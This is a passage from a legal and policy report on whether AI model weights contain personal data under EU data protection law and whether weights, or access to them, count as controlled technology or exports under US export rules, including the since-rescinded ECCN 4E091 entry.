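Other lawyers and regulators soon took a different view. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, pointed out that anyone can ask ChatGPT who runs the Swiss data protection authority and get a name that was not in the question. The firm treats the prompt as the means of identification, and would assess for each application how likely people are to enter such a prompt. In October 2024 the data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, accepted that numerically coded data can identify a person. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority expects providers to assess whether outsiders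 can obtain personal data as output.

### The European Data Protection Board's test of likelihood

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board replied in December that it does not always do so. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. This contradicts Hamburg's first argument.

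Some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to supply information about people in the training data. The Board's examples include a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Every other model trained on personal data needs an individual assessment. It is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training. One is the likelihood that somebody will extract personal data directly from the model. The other is the likelihood that somebody will obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. (The Board uses "extraction" mainly for deducing data from the model itself, with little or no prompting, while the researchers discussed earlier use it for text that the model outputs.)

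Regulators must judge both likelihoods by "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, a phrase from the GDPR's preamble. The Board lists five kinds of evidence:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual and precise the records are
- the circumstances of release, such as limits on who has access
- other information that would help someone identify a person
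- the cost and time needed to get that information
- current technology and how it is developing

The same weights can therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. The Board would allow different levels of testing for a model available only to a company's employees and one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. It also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model, so an open-weight model would have to pass without relying on output filters.

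The Board does not say how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. Suppose a model outputs a person's real phone number once in every 100,000 times it is asked a certain question. An ordinary user will almost certainly never see the number, but someone who asks the question 300,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once. At the price per query in the study that Hamburg discounted, this would cost $2.40. Picking out the right number from all the wrong ones would be harder, so Hamburg's point about verification still matters to how likely identification is, but it does not show that the weights hold no personal data.

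### What a developer has to show

Failed attempts to obtain data prove little, so it matters who must supply the evidence, and the Board requires the developer to do so. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation and other evidence that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

Regulators should look at how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out and whether it used training methods that limit memorization. One such method is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record affects the weights much. They should also ask who tested the model, when and how thoroughly. The Board warns that passing a test against a known attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack.

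The documentation should ideally include the threat model (the attackers and methods the developer considered), the test results and the ratio of training data to parameters. This ratio indicates how much of the whole collection could fit in the weights but, as the capacity estimates showed, reveals little about any one record. The Board does not treat any item on its list as conclusive.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend excluding certain kinds of sites and data before collecting training data, and filtering again afterward.

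The two regulators also disagree about what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully:

| | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do weights hold personal data? | No | Sometimes, depending on the model and who can use it |
| Does unlawful training affect the developer's later use of the model? | No | Possibly, unless the model is anonymous |
| Must another company that deploys the model check how the developer trained it? | No, the violation is the developer's alone | Yes, if the model holds personal data |

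The Board's opinion is addressed to national regulators, who should take the "utmost account" of it. It does not directly bind developers.

### Personal data for one holder and not for another

In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) that the same information can be personal data for one organization and not for another. The case did not involve AI. An EU agency had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form, so Deloitte would need additional information to tell who wrote them. The Court held that pseudonymized data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the agency still had to tell the commenters that it would share their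 data, since it could identify them when it collected the comments.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn this into a general method for assessing what each relevant holder could do with the data. The Board adopted them as a draft in July 2026, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives October 30 as the end of the public consultation. The guidelines cover data in general, but several of their rules would make a considerable difference if regulators applied them to weights.

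If a holder is reasonably likely to transfer data to somebody who may be able to identify the people in it, the data can become personal data for the original holder too. A developer that planned to publish its model's weights therefore could not rely on its own inability to extract personal data from the model. The Board also cites *OC v Commission*, in which the Court assessed a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because they were among its intended readers and have better research skills than the average person. By the same reasoning, regulators would have to judge an open-weight model by what its more capable users could do.

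The draft is stricter than Hamburg about unlawful means. Regulators may generally assume that people obey the law, but not if there is evidence of a concrete risk that somebody will break it. They may need to consider rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition, so a license that forbids users from extracting personal data from open weights would be of limited help. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody will be motivated to try.

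If a dataset contains both anonymous and personal data, its holder must treat all of it as personal data unless the holder handles the two kinds separately. Developers generally cannot separate what a model has learned about one person from the rest of the weights, so a single person's data could bring all of the weights under the GDPR.

Finally, anonymous data can become personal again if better techniques or newly available information make identification realistic, and the Board recommends reassessing anonymity periodically. An unaltered file can therefore change legal status, as it can under the retrievability test in copyright.

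### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to add a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal under the change just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they wanted the definition to set out what personal data is, not what it isn't.

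The member states sided with the regulators in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. The addition might resemble what the Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) proposed in April, which was to move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the preamble into the body of the regulation and ask the Board for an opinion on when pseudonymization works. Negotiations on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

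The October text also includes a new Article 88bis on the legal ground for using personal data in AI. The campaign group noyb strongly opposes the article, arguing in *AI* (2026) that it would in effect let companies use almost any personal data for AI without consent. White describes the text more neutrally, as a clarification that keeps safeguards. On either reading, the article would make it easier to justify holding personal data in a model but would not change whether the model holds any.

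### The test applied to hazardous information

The likelihood test suits hazardous information better than copyright's tests do, because it covers facts in any form. An official who adopted it would ask how likely a particular recipient is to get a controlled design out of the model by realistic means, and would not have to locate the design in the weights or show that the model had memorized a document. The answer could differ between a filtered service for approved customers and a public download, which seems right because the risk differs too.

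But much of this flexibility disappears for open weights, because anyone can receive them. For weapons information, the most capable recipients may matter most. Yet a government laboratory might get more out of a model than anyone else while needing it least, so a regulator would have to decide which users to judge the model by.

The threshold is a bigger problem. A vague threshold is workable in data protection because many developers that cross it can continue if they have a legal ground and respect people's rights. In export control, developers that cross the threshold may need a government license before sharing the file, so they would need to know in advance where it is. The export-control threshold should probably also depend on the possible harm. Under the GDPR, a person's hobby and medical diagnosis are both personal data, although stricter rules apply to the diagnosis. A one-in-a-million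 chance of obtaining a workable weapon design may be significant even though the same chance of obtaining a phone number may well not be. The later section on policy discusses where to set a threshold for weapons-related information.

Measuring what a model holds also requires someone who can check its answers. Mia Müller can easily tell whether a chatbot has her birthday right, but only someone who already knows a secret design can tell whether a model has described it correctly, and few people are allowed to know it. Most developers would need a government's help to produce the necessary evidence, and publishing a detailed record of the tests might itself be dangerous.

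The test would need two changes to work for hazardous information. The Board considers only people whose data the developer used in training, but a model may infer a dangerous fact that was in none of its training documents. The GDPR can also apply to information that is already public, such as the name of the Swiss data protection commissioner, while export rules generally exempt published information. The test would therefore have to compare what people can get from the model with what they could find without it.

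## Whether weights meet the definition of controlled technology

Export officials start with an item on a control list, such as a radar or a machine tool, and ask whether what someone wants to send abroad would help the recipient make or use that item. General-purpose models are hard to classify this way because developers do not build them for any one item. Their weights could still need a license if they contain information that would help someone make or use a listed item.

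Three sets of definitions matter most. ITAR and the EAR are US law. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, Britain and most EU members, on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its lists have no legal force of their own, but the members base their national rules on them. (Nuclear weapons information has its own US law, which a later section covers.)

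### Technical data, technology and software

eCFR's *Technical data*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the ITAR definition of the term. The definition mainly covers information "required for the design, development, production", repair or similar activities involving defense articles, which are the items on the US Munitions List. It also covers classified information about these articles, information under an invention secrecy order, and software "directly related to defense articles".

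The word "required" does not apply to classified information, which only has to relate to a defense article. A classified maintenance schedule for a missile would therefore meet the definition even if it would not help anyone build the missile. This matters for the Pentagon's plan to let companies train models on classified data, because if a model memorized the schedule, its developer could not avoid the definition by showing that the schedule was useless to an arms maker.

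The definition excludes principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", information in the public domain, basic marketing material and general descriptions of a system. Most of what a general model learns about weapons from encyclopedias, news stories and textbooks would probably fall under these exclusions.

The EAR, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, defines technology similarly. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes it as "information necessary for" developing, producing, using or repairing an item, among other activities. The information can take any form, and the examples include blueprints, tables, electronic media and "models". "Models" appears between diagrams and formulae, so the drafters probably had engineering models in mind. But the examples are only illustrative and do not exclude information that people need a machine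 to read.

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", as quoted in a 2026 SIPRI analysis. The definition covers technical data and technical assistance. Since its examples of technical data include models, SIPRI concludes that "technology" could conceivably cover trained AI models, as well as the algorithms and data behind them.

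None of these definitions specifies how easy the information must be to obtain. An export official therefore has no equivalent of the European likelihood test to apply to a passage that a model would output once in 10²¹ tries. A developer could argue that information nobody will ever see is not "necessary" for making anything, but the official could reply that the definition covers information in any form.

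It is also unclear whether weights are information or software. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that a computer can execute. A weights file contains numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations, so under a literal reading weights are not software. However, weights determine the model's behavior far more than the program's code does, and developers often distribute the two together, so an official could reasonably treat the package as software. According to SIPRI, governments may control AI models as either information or software.

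Whether the official treats weights as information or software affects which test applies. Under both ITAR and Wassenaar, the test for information is whether it is "required". For software, the ITAR test is whether it is directly related to a defense article, and the Wassenaar test is generally whether it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item.

### The narrow meaning of "required"

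The EAR use "required" much more narrowly than ordinary English does. Under BIS's definition, technology is required only if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of the item. In the ordinary sense, a factory making advanced radars also requires electricity, arithmetic and a great deal of general engineering.

BIS explains this with an imaginary product X, which is on the control list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer with technologies A, B and C can make a version that reaches 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E count as "required", although nobody could build the controlled version without the other three.

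Most of the information a general model can provide corresponds to A, B and C. Physics, programming and standard manufacturing methods are useful for making controlled items, but just as useful for making uncontrolled ones. A model could therefore greatly help a weapons engineer without containing any required technology.

Technology with many uses can still be controlled. BIS states that different products may share required technology, so D would still be required for product X even if it also improved washing machines. To show that its weights fall outside the definition, a developer therefore has to argue that the weights do not contain D or E, rather than point to the model's wide range of uses.

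The test is also easier to meet for some items than for others. The list describes certain military aircraft by purpose rather than by speed or range. For these aircraft, BIS counts any technology peculiar to making them for military use, "regardless of significance". A model might have memorized a minor detail like this without anyone considering it dangerous.

ITAR's definition of technical data uses the word "required" without explaining it. Commerce revised the EAR's definitions in 2016, partly to make them more consistent with ITAR (Federal Register, 2016). It would therefore be natural for a lawyer reading ITAR to consult the EAR's definition of "required", although that definition does not bind the State Department.

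### "Specially designed" and the developer's purpose

The EAR define "specially designed" in two steps. The first covers any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled features, as well as software and parts for use in or with a listed item. The second excludes some of the software and parts that the first covers, including general-purpose software that its developer did not create for a particular product or type of product.

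To use this release, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design plans, marketing plans or contracts. The developer of a general chatbot should have plenty of these. If it later sold the same model to an arms manufacturer, the original documents would still show that it had built the model for general use. But if the developer fine-tuned a version for one of the manufacturer's weapons, that version would need its own classification.

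An item does not meet the definition merely because someone could misuse it. For example, one entry on the list covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. Someone might misuse a garage door opener for this purpose, since it sends electrical signals, but BIS places it outside the entry because it lacks the special properties that such equipment needs.

SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model needs a license. Training data is often better evidence of a model's purpose, because the choices people make when they select and label data for a certain task increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission others to do it, which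 makes it easier to connect the resulting model to a controlled item.

By the same reasoning, models built for general use normally fall outside the lists. SIPRI warns that manufacturers may still put such models into sensitive military systems, so evidence about how a model was developed doesn't replace an ordinary assessment of the product. But it finds that governments could not control every widely useful model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

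Looking for signs of purpose works well for models that somebody builds into a weapon, but less well for hazardous knowledge that a model picks up by accident. A company that trains on most of the public web does not intend to teach its model about any particular missile. Its planning documents would accurately reflect this, but they would not show whether the model had learned something about the missile anyway.

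### Three models as examples

An exporter classifying a model has to determine which item on a control list the model relates to, whether the model is information or software, whether it is required or specially designed for the features that put the item on the list, and whether an exclusion applies.

The table applies these questions to three imaginary models. The first is a small model that a defense contractor trains for a listed sensor, and the sensor reaches its controlled level of performance only when the model is running. The second is a general model that has memorized two pages of a controlled manual. The third is a general model whose developer used only public sources.

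| Question | Model for a sensor | General model with two memorized pages | General model trained on public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item? | The sensor | Whatever the pages describe | None in particular |
| Information or software? | Probably software | The pages are information | Arguably either |
| Required or specially designed? | Yes | Only if the pages give the controlled details | Usually not |
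| Does an exclusion apply? | Probably not | Depends on whether and how the manual became public | Yes for the published facts, less clearly for new conclusions |
| Likely result | Controlled | Unsettled | Normally not controlled |

The sensor model is the easiest to classify because the contractor built it for a listed item, which requires it in the same way that product X requires technologies D and E. The classification does not depend on what the model's weights have memorized, and would be the same if the contractor had trained the model only on public recordings and it could not reproduce any of them.

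The two memorized pages are much harder to classify. If they contain only textbook engineering or a general description of the product, they are not controlled. But if they explain exactly how to reach the controlled level of performance, they would fit the definition of technology quite well, because they are information necessary for production and are stored in an electronic file.

BIS's definition of "required" is difficult to apply to weights because it covers "only that portion" of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled features. An exporter could take the two controlled pages out of a paper manual and send the rest, but developers can't identify which weights encode a passage or reliably remove the passage from a model. An official would have to control the whole file or disregard the pages.

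Controlling the whole file because of two pages of information would have enormous consequences. A developer who didn't know that the model had memorized those pages might still be liable. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning that it doesn't require intent or knowledge.

Disregarding the pages would also be hard to justify. If memorized text never counted, a company could avoid the license requirement for a manual by training a model to recite it and exporting the model. The most sensible test is probably whether the recipient could realistically get the pages out of the model, as in copyright's functional test and the European test of likelihood. But an official who applied that test would be adding a condition that is not in the export definitions.

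A model trained on public sources normally falls outside the control lists because it is not tied to a particular item and its general knowledge is not specific to any controlled feature. Its developer could still need a license under catch-all controls. SIPRI notes that these apply to unlisted software and technology destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Catch-all controls depend on who will use the model and for what purpose, so an official can apply them without knowing what the weights contain.

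### Public facts and new conclusions

The ITAR exclude public information, and *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (eCFR) repeats the exclusion. The EAR have a similar one. Just Security explains that controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate.

Just Security gives three reasons why a model trained only on public documents may still contain information that is not public. Its article is about models' answers to users, but some of the reasoning also applies to weights.

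The most important reason is that models can combine facts from many sources into information that no source contains. Suppose one published paper describes technology D and another describes technology E, but nobody has published how to use them together to make product X. If a model generates that method, it has produced unpublished information that may be required for product X. On a literal reading, the exclusion covers the two papers but not the combination.

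The opposing argument is that anyone could have read both papers and reached the same conclusion. This is persuasive if the conclusion is obvious from the papers, because keeping it secret would then achieve very little, but less so if reaching it would take a team of specialists several years. The definitions do not distinguish between these cases, so an official would have to judge how far a conclusion can be from the published facts before it counts as new.

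For weights, it also matters when the model combines published facts into an unpublished conclusion. If it combines them while answering a user, the weights held only the published facts, and the answer may be controlled although the weights are not. If it combines them during training, the weights may already contain the conclusion. The experiment in which GPT-3.5 learned that "City 50337" was Paris suggests that this can happen with simple facts. No test can yet show, for every answer a large model gives, when the model combined the facts.

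Just Security's second reason is that the two exclusions have different conditions. Under the EAR, information generally counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, so posting it on an open website is enough. ITAR lists particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research of the kind researchers ordinarily publish. If the controlled manual in the earlier example had appeared on a website, its two pages might be exempt under the EAR but not under ITAR.

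This matters for developers because most of their training text comes from websites. A company that trained only on documents available to everyone online would have a good argument under the EAR. Under ITAR it might also have to know how each document about a defense article became public, which would be very difficult for a collection of trillions of tokens.

Just Security argues that a chatbot's answer to one user is not published just because anybody can use the chatbot, since the service writes the answer for that person and does not distribute it to the public. This seems right for new information. But if the answer merely repeats a paper held in university libraries, the information was already public.

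Just Security does not address whether releasing a model's weights openly also makes public the information they encode. When a developer posts weights for anyone to download, the file itself is publicly available, at least if the license does not limit passing it on. The same is not obviously true of everything the file encodes. A fact that the model would state in response to a simple question is about as accessible as a fact on a website, but the public cannot read a passage that nobody has managed to extract, even though the file containing it is public.

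### Testing models for controlled information

The Law Reform Institute tested whether commercial models could already produce controlled information, and described the results in the Just Security article. It worked with an ITAR expert who had analyzed for the State Department whether particular products fell under the rules. The institute and the expert tested models from four leading US developers on several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category.

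The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a more determined user might have obtained more. The institute has not disclosed the categories because doing so would show people where to look.

The result is limited because a model could meet the description by producing such information in one category, even if it failed in all the others. The institute describes the tests as a proof of concept, and the article does not report how many questions the testers asked or what share of the answers the expert considered controlled. Keeping the categories secret is reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

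Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were right, and an expert can more easily tell that an answer looks like technical data than that it works. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because a mistaken explanation of how to reach a controlled level of performance does not help anyone reach it, so it is hard to see how the explanation could be "required".

The tests also do not show how the models produced their answers. The models might have memorized a document, combined published facts or learned the information from text that was never properly public. Only some of these possibilities would mean that the weights held controlled information before the testers asked. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model's answers can be controlled technology than that its weights can.

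Even so, the results make it hard to argue that no general model could contain such information. A specialist who reviewed the content of the answers thought that at least some of them probably met the definition, which applies whether a person or a machine wrote them. The models were also publicly available.

### The US entry for model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put some weights on the control list directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited exports of AI chips and added a new entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

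BIS classified weights as technology rather than software. In the entry's number, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while software entries have a D. Because the entry covered weights by name, exporters of the models it described no longer had to identify another item that the weights related to or determine whether the weights were required for it.

The main criterion was the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed-weight models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if their training had exceeded the threshold. A license exception also let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights to many destinations.

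The exemption for weaker models meant that a model's weights could leave the list without changing. If another company published a better model, a closed-weight model that had needed a license in March might not need one in April, even though users could get the same information about weapons from it.

The rule also covered some weights from outside the United States. AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that the rule applied to sufficiently large models trained in foreign data centers that used certain advanced chips, and to later fine-tuned versions of those models. US law applied to these weights because of the equipment used to make them. This resembles Getty's argument against Stability AI, but an export regulator can write such a rule without showing that the weights contain any particular information.

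A separate part of the rule set security standards for approved data centers abroad but exempted the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The standards were evidently meant to prevent theft and uncontrolled transfers of closed-weight models without stopping companies from releasing open ones.

### A threshold for computation

Engineers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model with the formula

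C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 reflects the calculations needed to predict each token and then adjust the weights. The table uses this formula to compare four models with the threshold. The smallest and largest are invented, and the other two have sizes that appeared in the section on memorization.

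| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00006% |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

The smallest of these models would be more than a million times below the threshold even if a company trained it entirely on controlled manuals. The 70-billion-parameter model would also be far below it, although Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. The largest model would exceed the threshold even if its developer had trained it only on poetry.

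The threshold also could not distinguish a filtered model from an unfiltered one, because filtering hardly changes the amount of computation used in training. Carefully removing dangerous biology from the training data would therefore not have changed whether 4E091 covered a model.

Computation was still a sensible thing to measure, because a developer can calculate it before training begins and an official can check the figure without reading secret documents or asking the model dangerous questions. More computation also usually makes a model more capable, but better training methods and data can produce a strong model with fewer operations. The threshold was a crude but workable way to identify the most powerful models, though it did not show whether a given file contained a controlled design.

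The US government treated certain weights as sensitive because of what powerful models might be able to do, so the entry does not show that the government thought weights contained their training documents. The control is closer to one on a machine tool than one on a blueprint, even though the E in the classification number denotes technology.

### How the entry ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. This left 4E091 in an odd position for the next 18 months.

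The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, so the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also found that the blanket policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before the policy took effect.

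The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of powerful models to keep checking whether 4E091 covered their transactions. Commerce was not enforcing the entry, but the government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, and a later administration might have taken a different view.

The uncertainty largely ended on November 19, 2026, when a new rule on advanced chips took effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that BIS never enforced them. The rescission removes 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

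The United States therefore no longer has an entry specifically for weights, but the general definitions still apply. A contractor that wants to export the sensor model must still classify it as before, and the catch-all controls remain. The government also has other powers over AI models. The June 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models presumably relied on some of those powers, since BIS says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

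The new rule is again based on computing power. It requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computation to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. The rule is meant to limit who can train and run powerful models, and it does not address what information their weights contain.

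### Guidance for developers

Just Security reports that neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on how export rules apply to models' answers. It recommends that the two agencies focus on the most sensitive subjects, because developers cannot prevent every controlled answer without making their models much less useful. It also recommends that the agencies consider whether foreign models can provide the same information.

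The position outside the United States is similar. In a 2026 analysis, SIPRI called on governments to explain when they consider a model to be "required" technology or "specially designed or modified" software. Some countries interpret the second term more strictly than others. A company could therefore need a license to export a model from one Wassenaar member but not from another, although both use the same words.

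SIPRI also suggests adding entries to the Wassenaar or EU lists for particular sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition, with technical criteria for the models and training data. These entries would make models built for those uses easier to classify, but they would help less with classifying a general model that has memorized part of a controlled manual, because the manual could concern any item on the existing lists.

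A US developer that is unsure which rules apply to a model can ask the government for a formal decision. For the sensor model, the application could describe the sensor and what the model does for it. For a general model, the developer would have to describe what the weights contain, which neither the developer nor the reviewing official can fully determine.

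## Whether sharing or querying a model is an export

Even if a model's weights are controlled technology, the developer needs a license only to export them or to do something the rules treat as an export. It is harder to tell whether a model has been exported than whether a machine tool has, because the weights can stay on a server in the United States while people all over the world use them. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order treated such use as an export for the first time. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

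### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which contains the EAR's definitions, generally defines an export as sending or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. A deemed export happens inside the country, when someone releases or otherwise transfers technology or source code to a foreign person, which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident. The release is treated as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as an export to Canada. Similar rules cover items that move between foreign countries and technology that a company abroad releases to an employee from a third country.

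Release is narrower than access. A company releases technology if a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or if people exchange the technology in speech or writing. In its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS explained that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily show anyone how to build it. It added that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because by definition it has not revealed anything. Otherwise a company might need a license for every controlled file that a foreign employee's password could open, even files the employee never looked at. The law firm Steptoe (2016) reports that the State Department confirmed the same principle for ITAR that year.

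The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that programmers write source code as readable statements, which other software converts into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out. BIS says it treats source code as technology for this purpose, but doesn't explain why it leaves object code out. This is probably because a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, while someone with only the object code can run the program but can't easily see how it works. Sending object code out of the country is still an export.

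Weights resemble object code because a computer can use them but nobody can read them. If officials classified weights as software, a developer could therefore argue that giving them to a foreign employee in California is not a deemed export. The argument would fail if officials classified weights as technology, as the former entry 4E091 did.

### Four ways to share a model

The table applies these definitions to a model whose weights are on a US server and are subject to the EAR.

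| Event | Is it an export? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Normally outside the rules, because published items are not subject to the EAR | Restrictions on passing the file on |
| The developer sends the weights to a foreign office | Yes | End-to-end encryption |
| A foreign employee in the United States gets the weights | Probably, if weights are technology | Classifying weights as object code |
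| A foreign user sends a prompt and gets an answer | Not an export of the model under BIS's earlier guidance | Controlled technology in the answer |

When BIS revised its definitions, it confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR, provided that it is not classified. One commenter had objected that a company could apparently free controlled technology from the rules by publishing it, and another had called internet posting a loophole. Open release is therefore the least likely way of sharing weights to need a license under these rules, even though it spreads them most widely.

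However, BIS has made exceptions for some published encryption software and for posted files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, and both remain subject to the EAR. The firearm exception is an interesting precedent because it distinguishes a file that a machine can act on from a printed description of the same object. The government could write a similar exception for certain weights, but Part 734 did not contain one in August 2026.

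Sending weights to a foreign office is the simplest case of an export, since the file leaves the country. Whether the developer needs a license depends on the classification of the weights, the destination and the recipient. If the office shares the weights with an employee from a third country, that may count as a further transfer to the employee's country. BIS exempts some of these transfers, including many to permanent employees who are nationals only of certain close allies.

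Whether giving a foreign employee in the United States access to the weights counts as an export depends largely on what the employee can do with the file. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the weights as the "actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that access to them is probably a release. The deemed-export rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, and copying the weights to an engineer's computer fits that phrase well, even if one objects that looking at billions of numbers reveals nothing. An engineer who has permission to open the file but never opens it has only potential access.

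A user who sends a prompt never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 BIS stated that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from narrow exceptions such as American help with foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programs.

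The answer does reach the user, though. Rozenshtein points out that an answer could be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. In that case, sending it to a foreign user could be an export even if the weights were not controlled. An answer about French grammar, by contrast, would export nothing controlled even if the weights held an entire controlled manual. An official applying this theory would have to examine particular answers, but would not need to know what else the model contained.

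### Encrypted files and their keys

Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the owner protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets a US government standard or works at least as well. The data must stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. The owner also may not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, but data that only passes through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without exporting them.

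The exemption would be pointless if people could freely share the keys, so anyone who supplies a key or password knowing that this will result in an unauthorized release needs the same permission as for the technology itself. BIS originally proposed treating the transfer of keys as an export. Commenters objected that keys would then become controlled items separate from the data, so BIS tied the final rule to the data that the key unlocks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later clarified that software includes object code for this purpose.

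BIS also holds that when a hacker uses a stolen password to take technology from a database, the hacker, not the company that stored the data, causes the release. The hacker can be liable even without knowing that the data is controlled.

These rules suggest an analogy with AI models, in which the weights are ciphertext (encrypted data) and prompts are the keys. The regulations do not make this comparison, but Haviv and colleagues make a similar one for copyright law, comparing weights to an encrypted file. If export law accepted the analogy, a developer could send weights abroad without exporting the information in them, and whoever wrote a prompt that extracted the information would be responsible for its release.

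The analogy works best for memorized text. Suppose someone knows that a certain prompt makes a model reproduce a controlled document, and sends that prompt to a foreign colleague who has the weights. This is very similar to sending the password to a file.

In most other ways the analogy fails. The exemption requires that no third party can decrypt the data, but anyone who has the weights can write prompts. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key, a common length, would take more than a billion billion years on average at a trillion guesses per second. A person looking for a fact in a model may need only an ordinary question, and many wordings will usually work.

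The right key restores an encrypted file exactly, but a prompt may produce part of a document, a mistaken version of it, or an answer that no document contained. Ciphertext is also useless without the key, while weights are a working product with thousands of uses. For a closed-weight model, comparing weights to ciphertext also assigns responsibility badly, because the developer runs the model and sends the answer, unlike a company whose database has been hacked.

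A developer that wants the exemption can encrypt the weights file itself. This protects the weights during transfer and storage, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. Using the key to give a foreign person the decrypted file can be a release.

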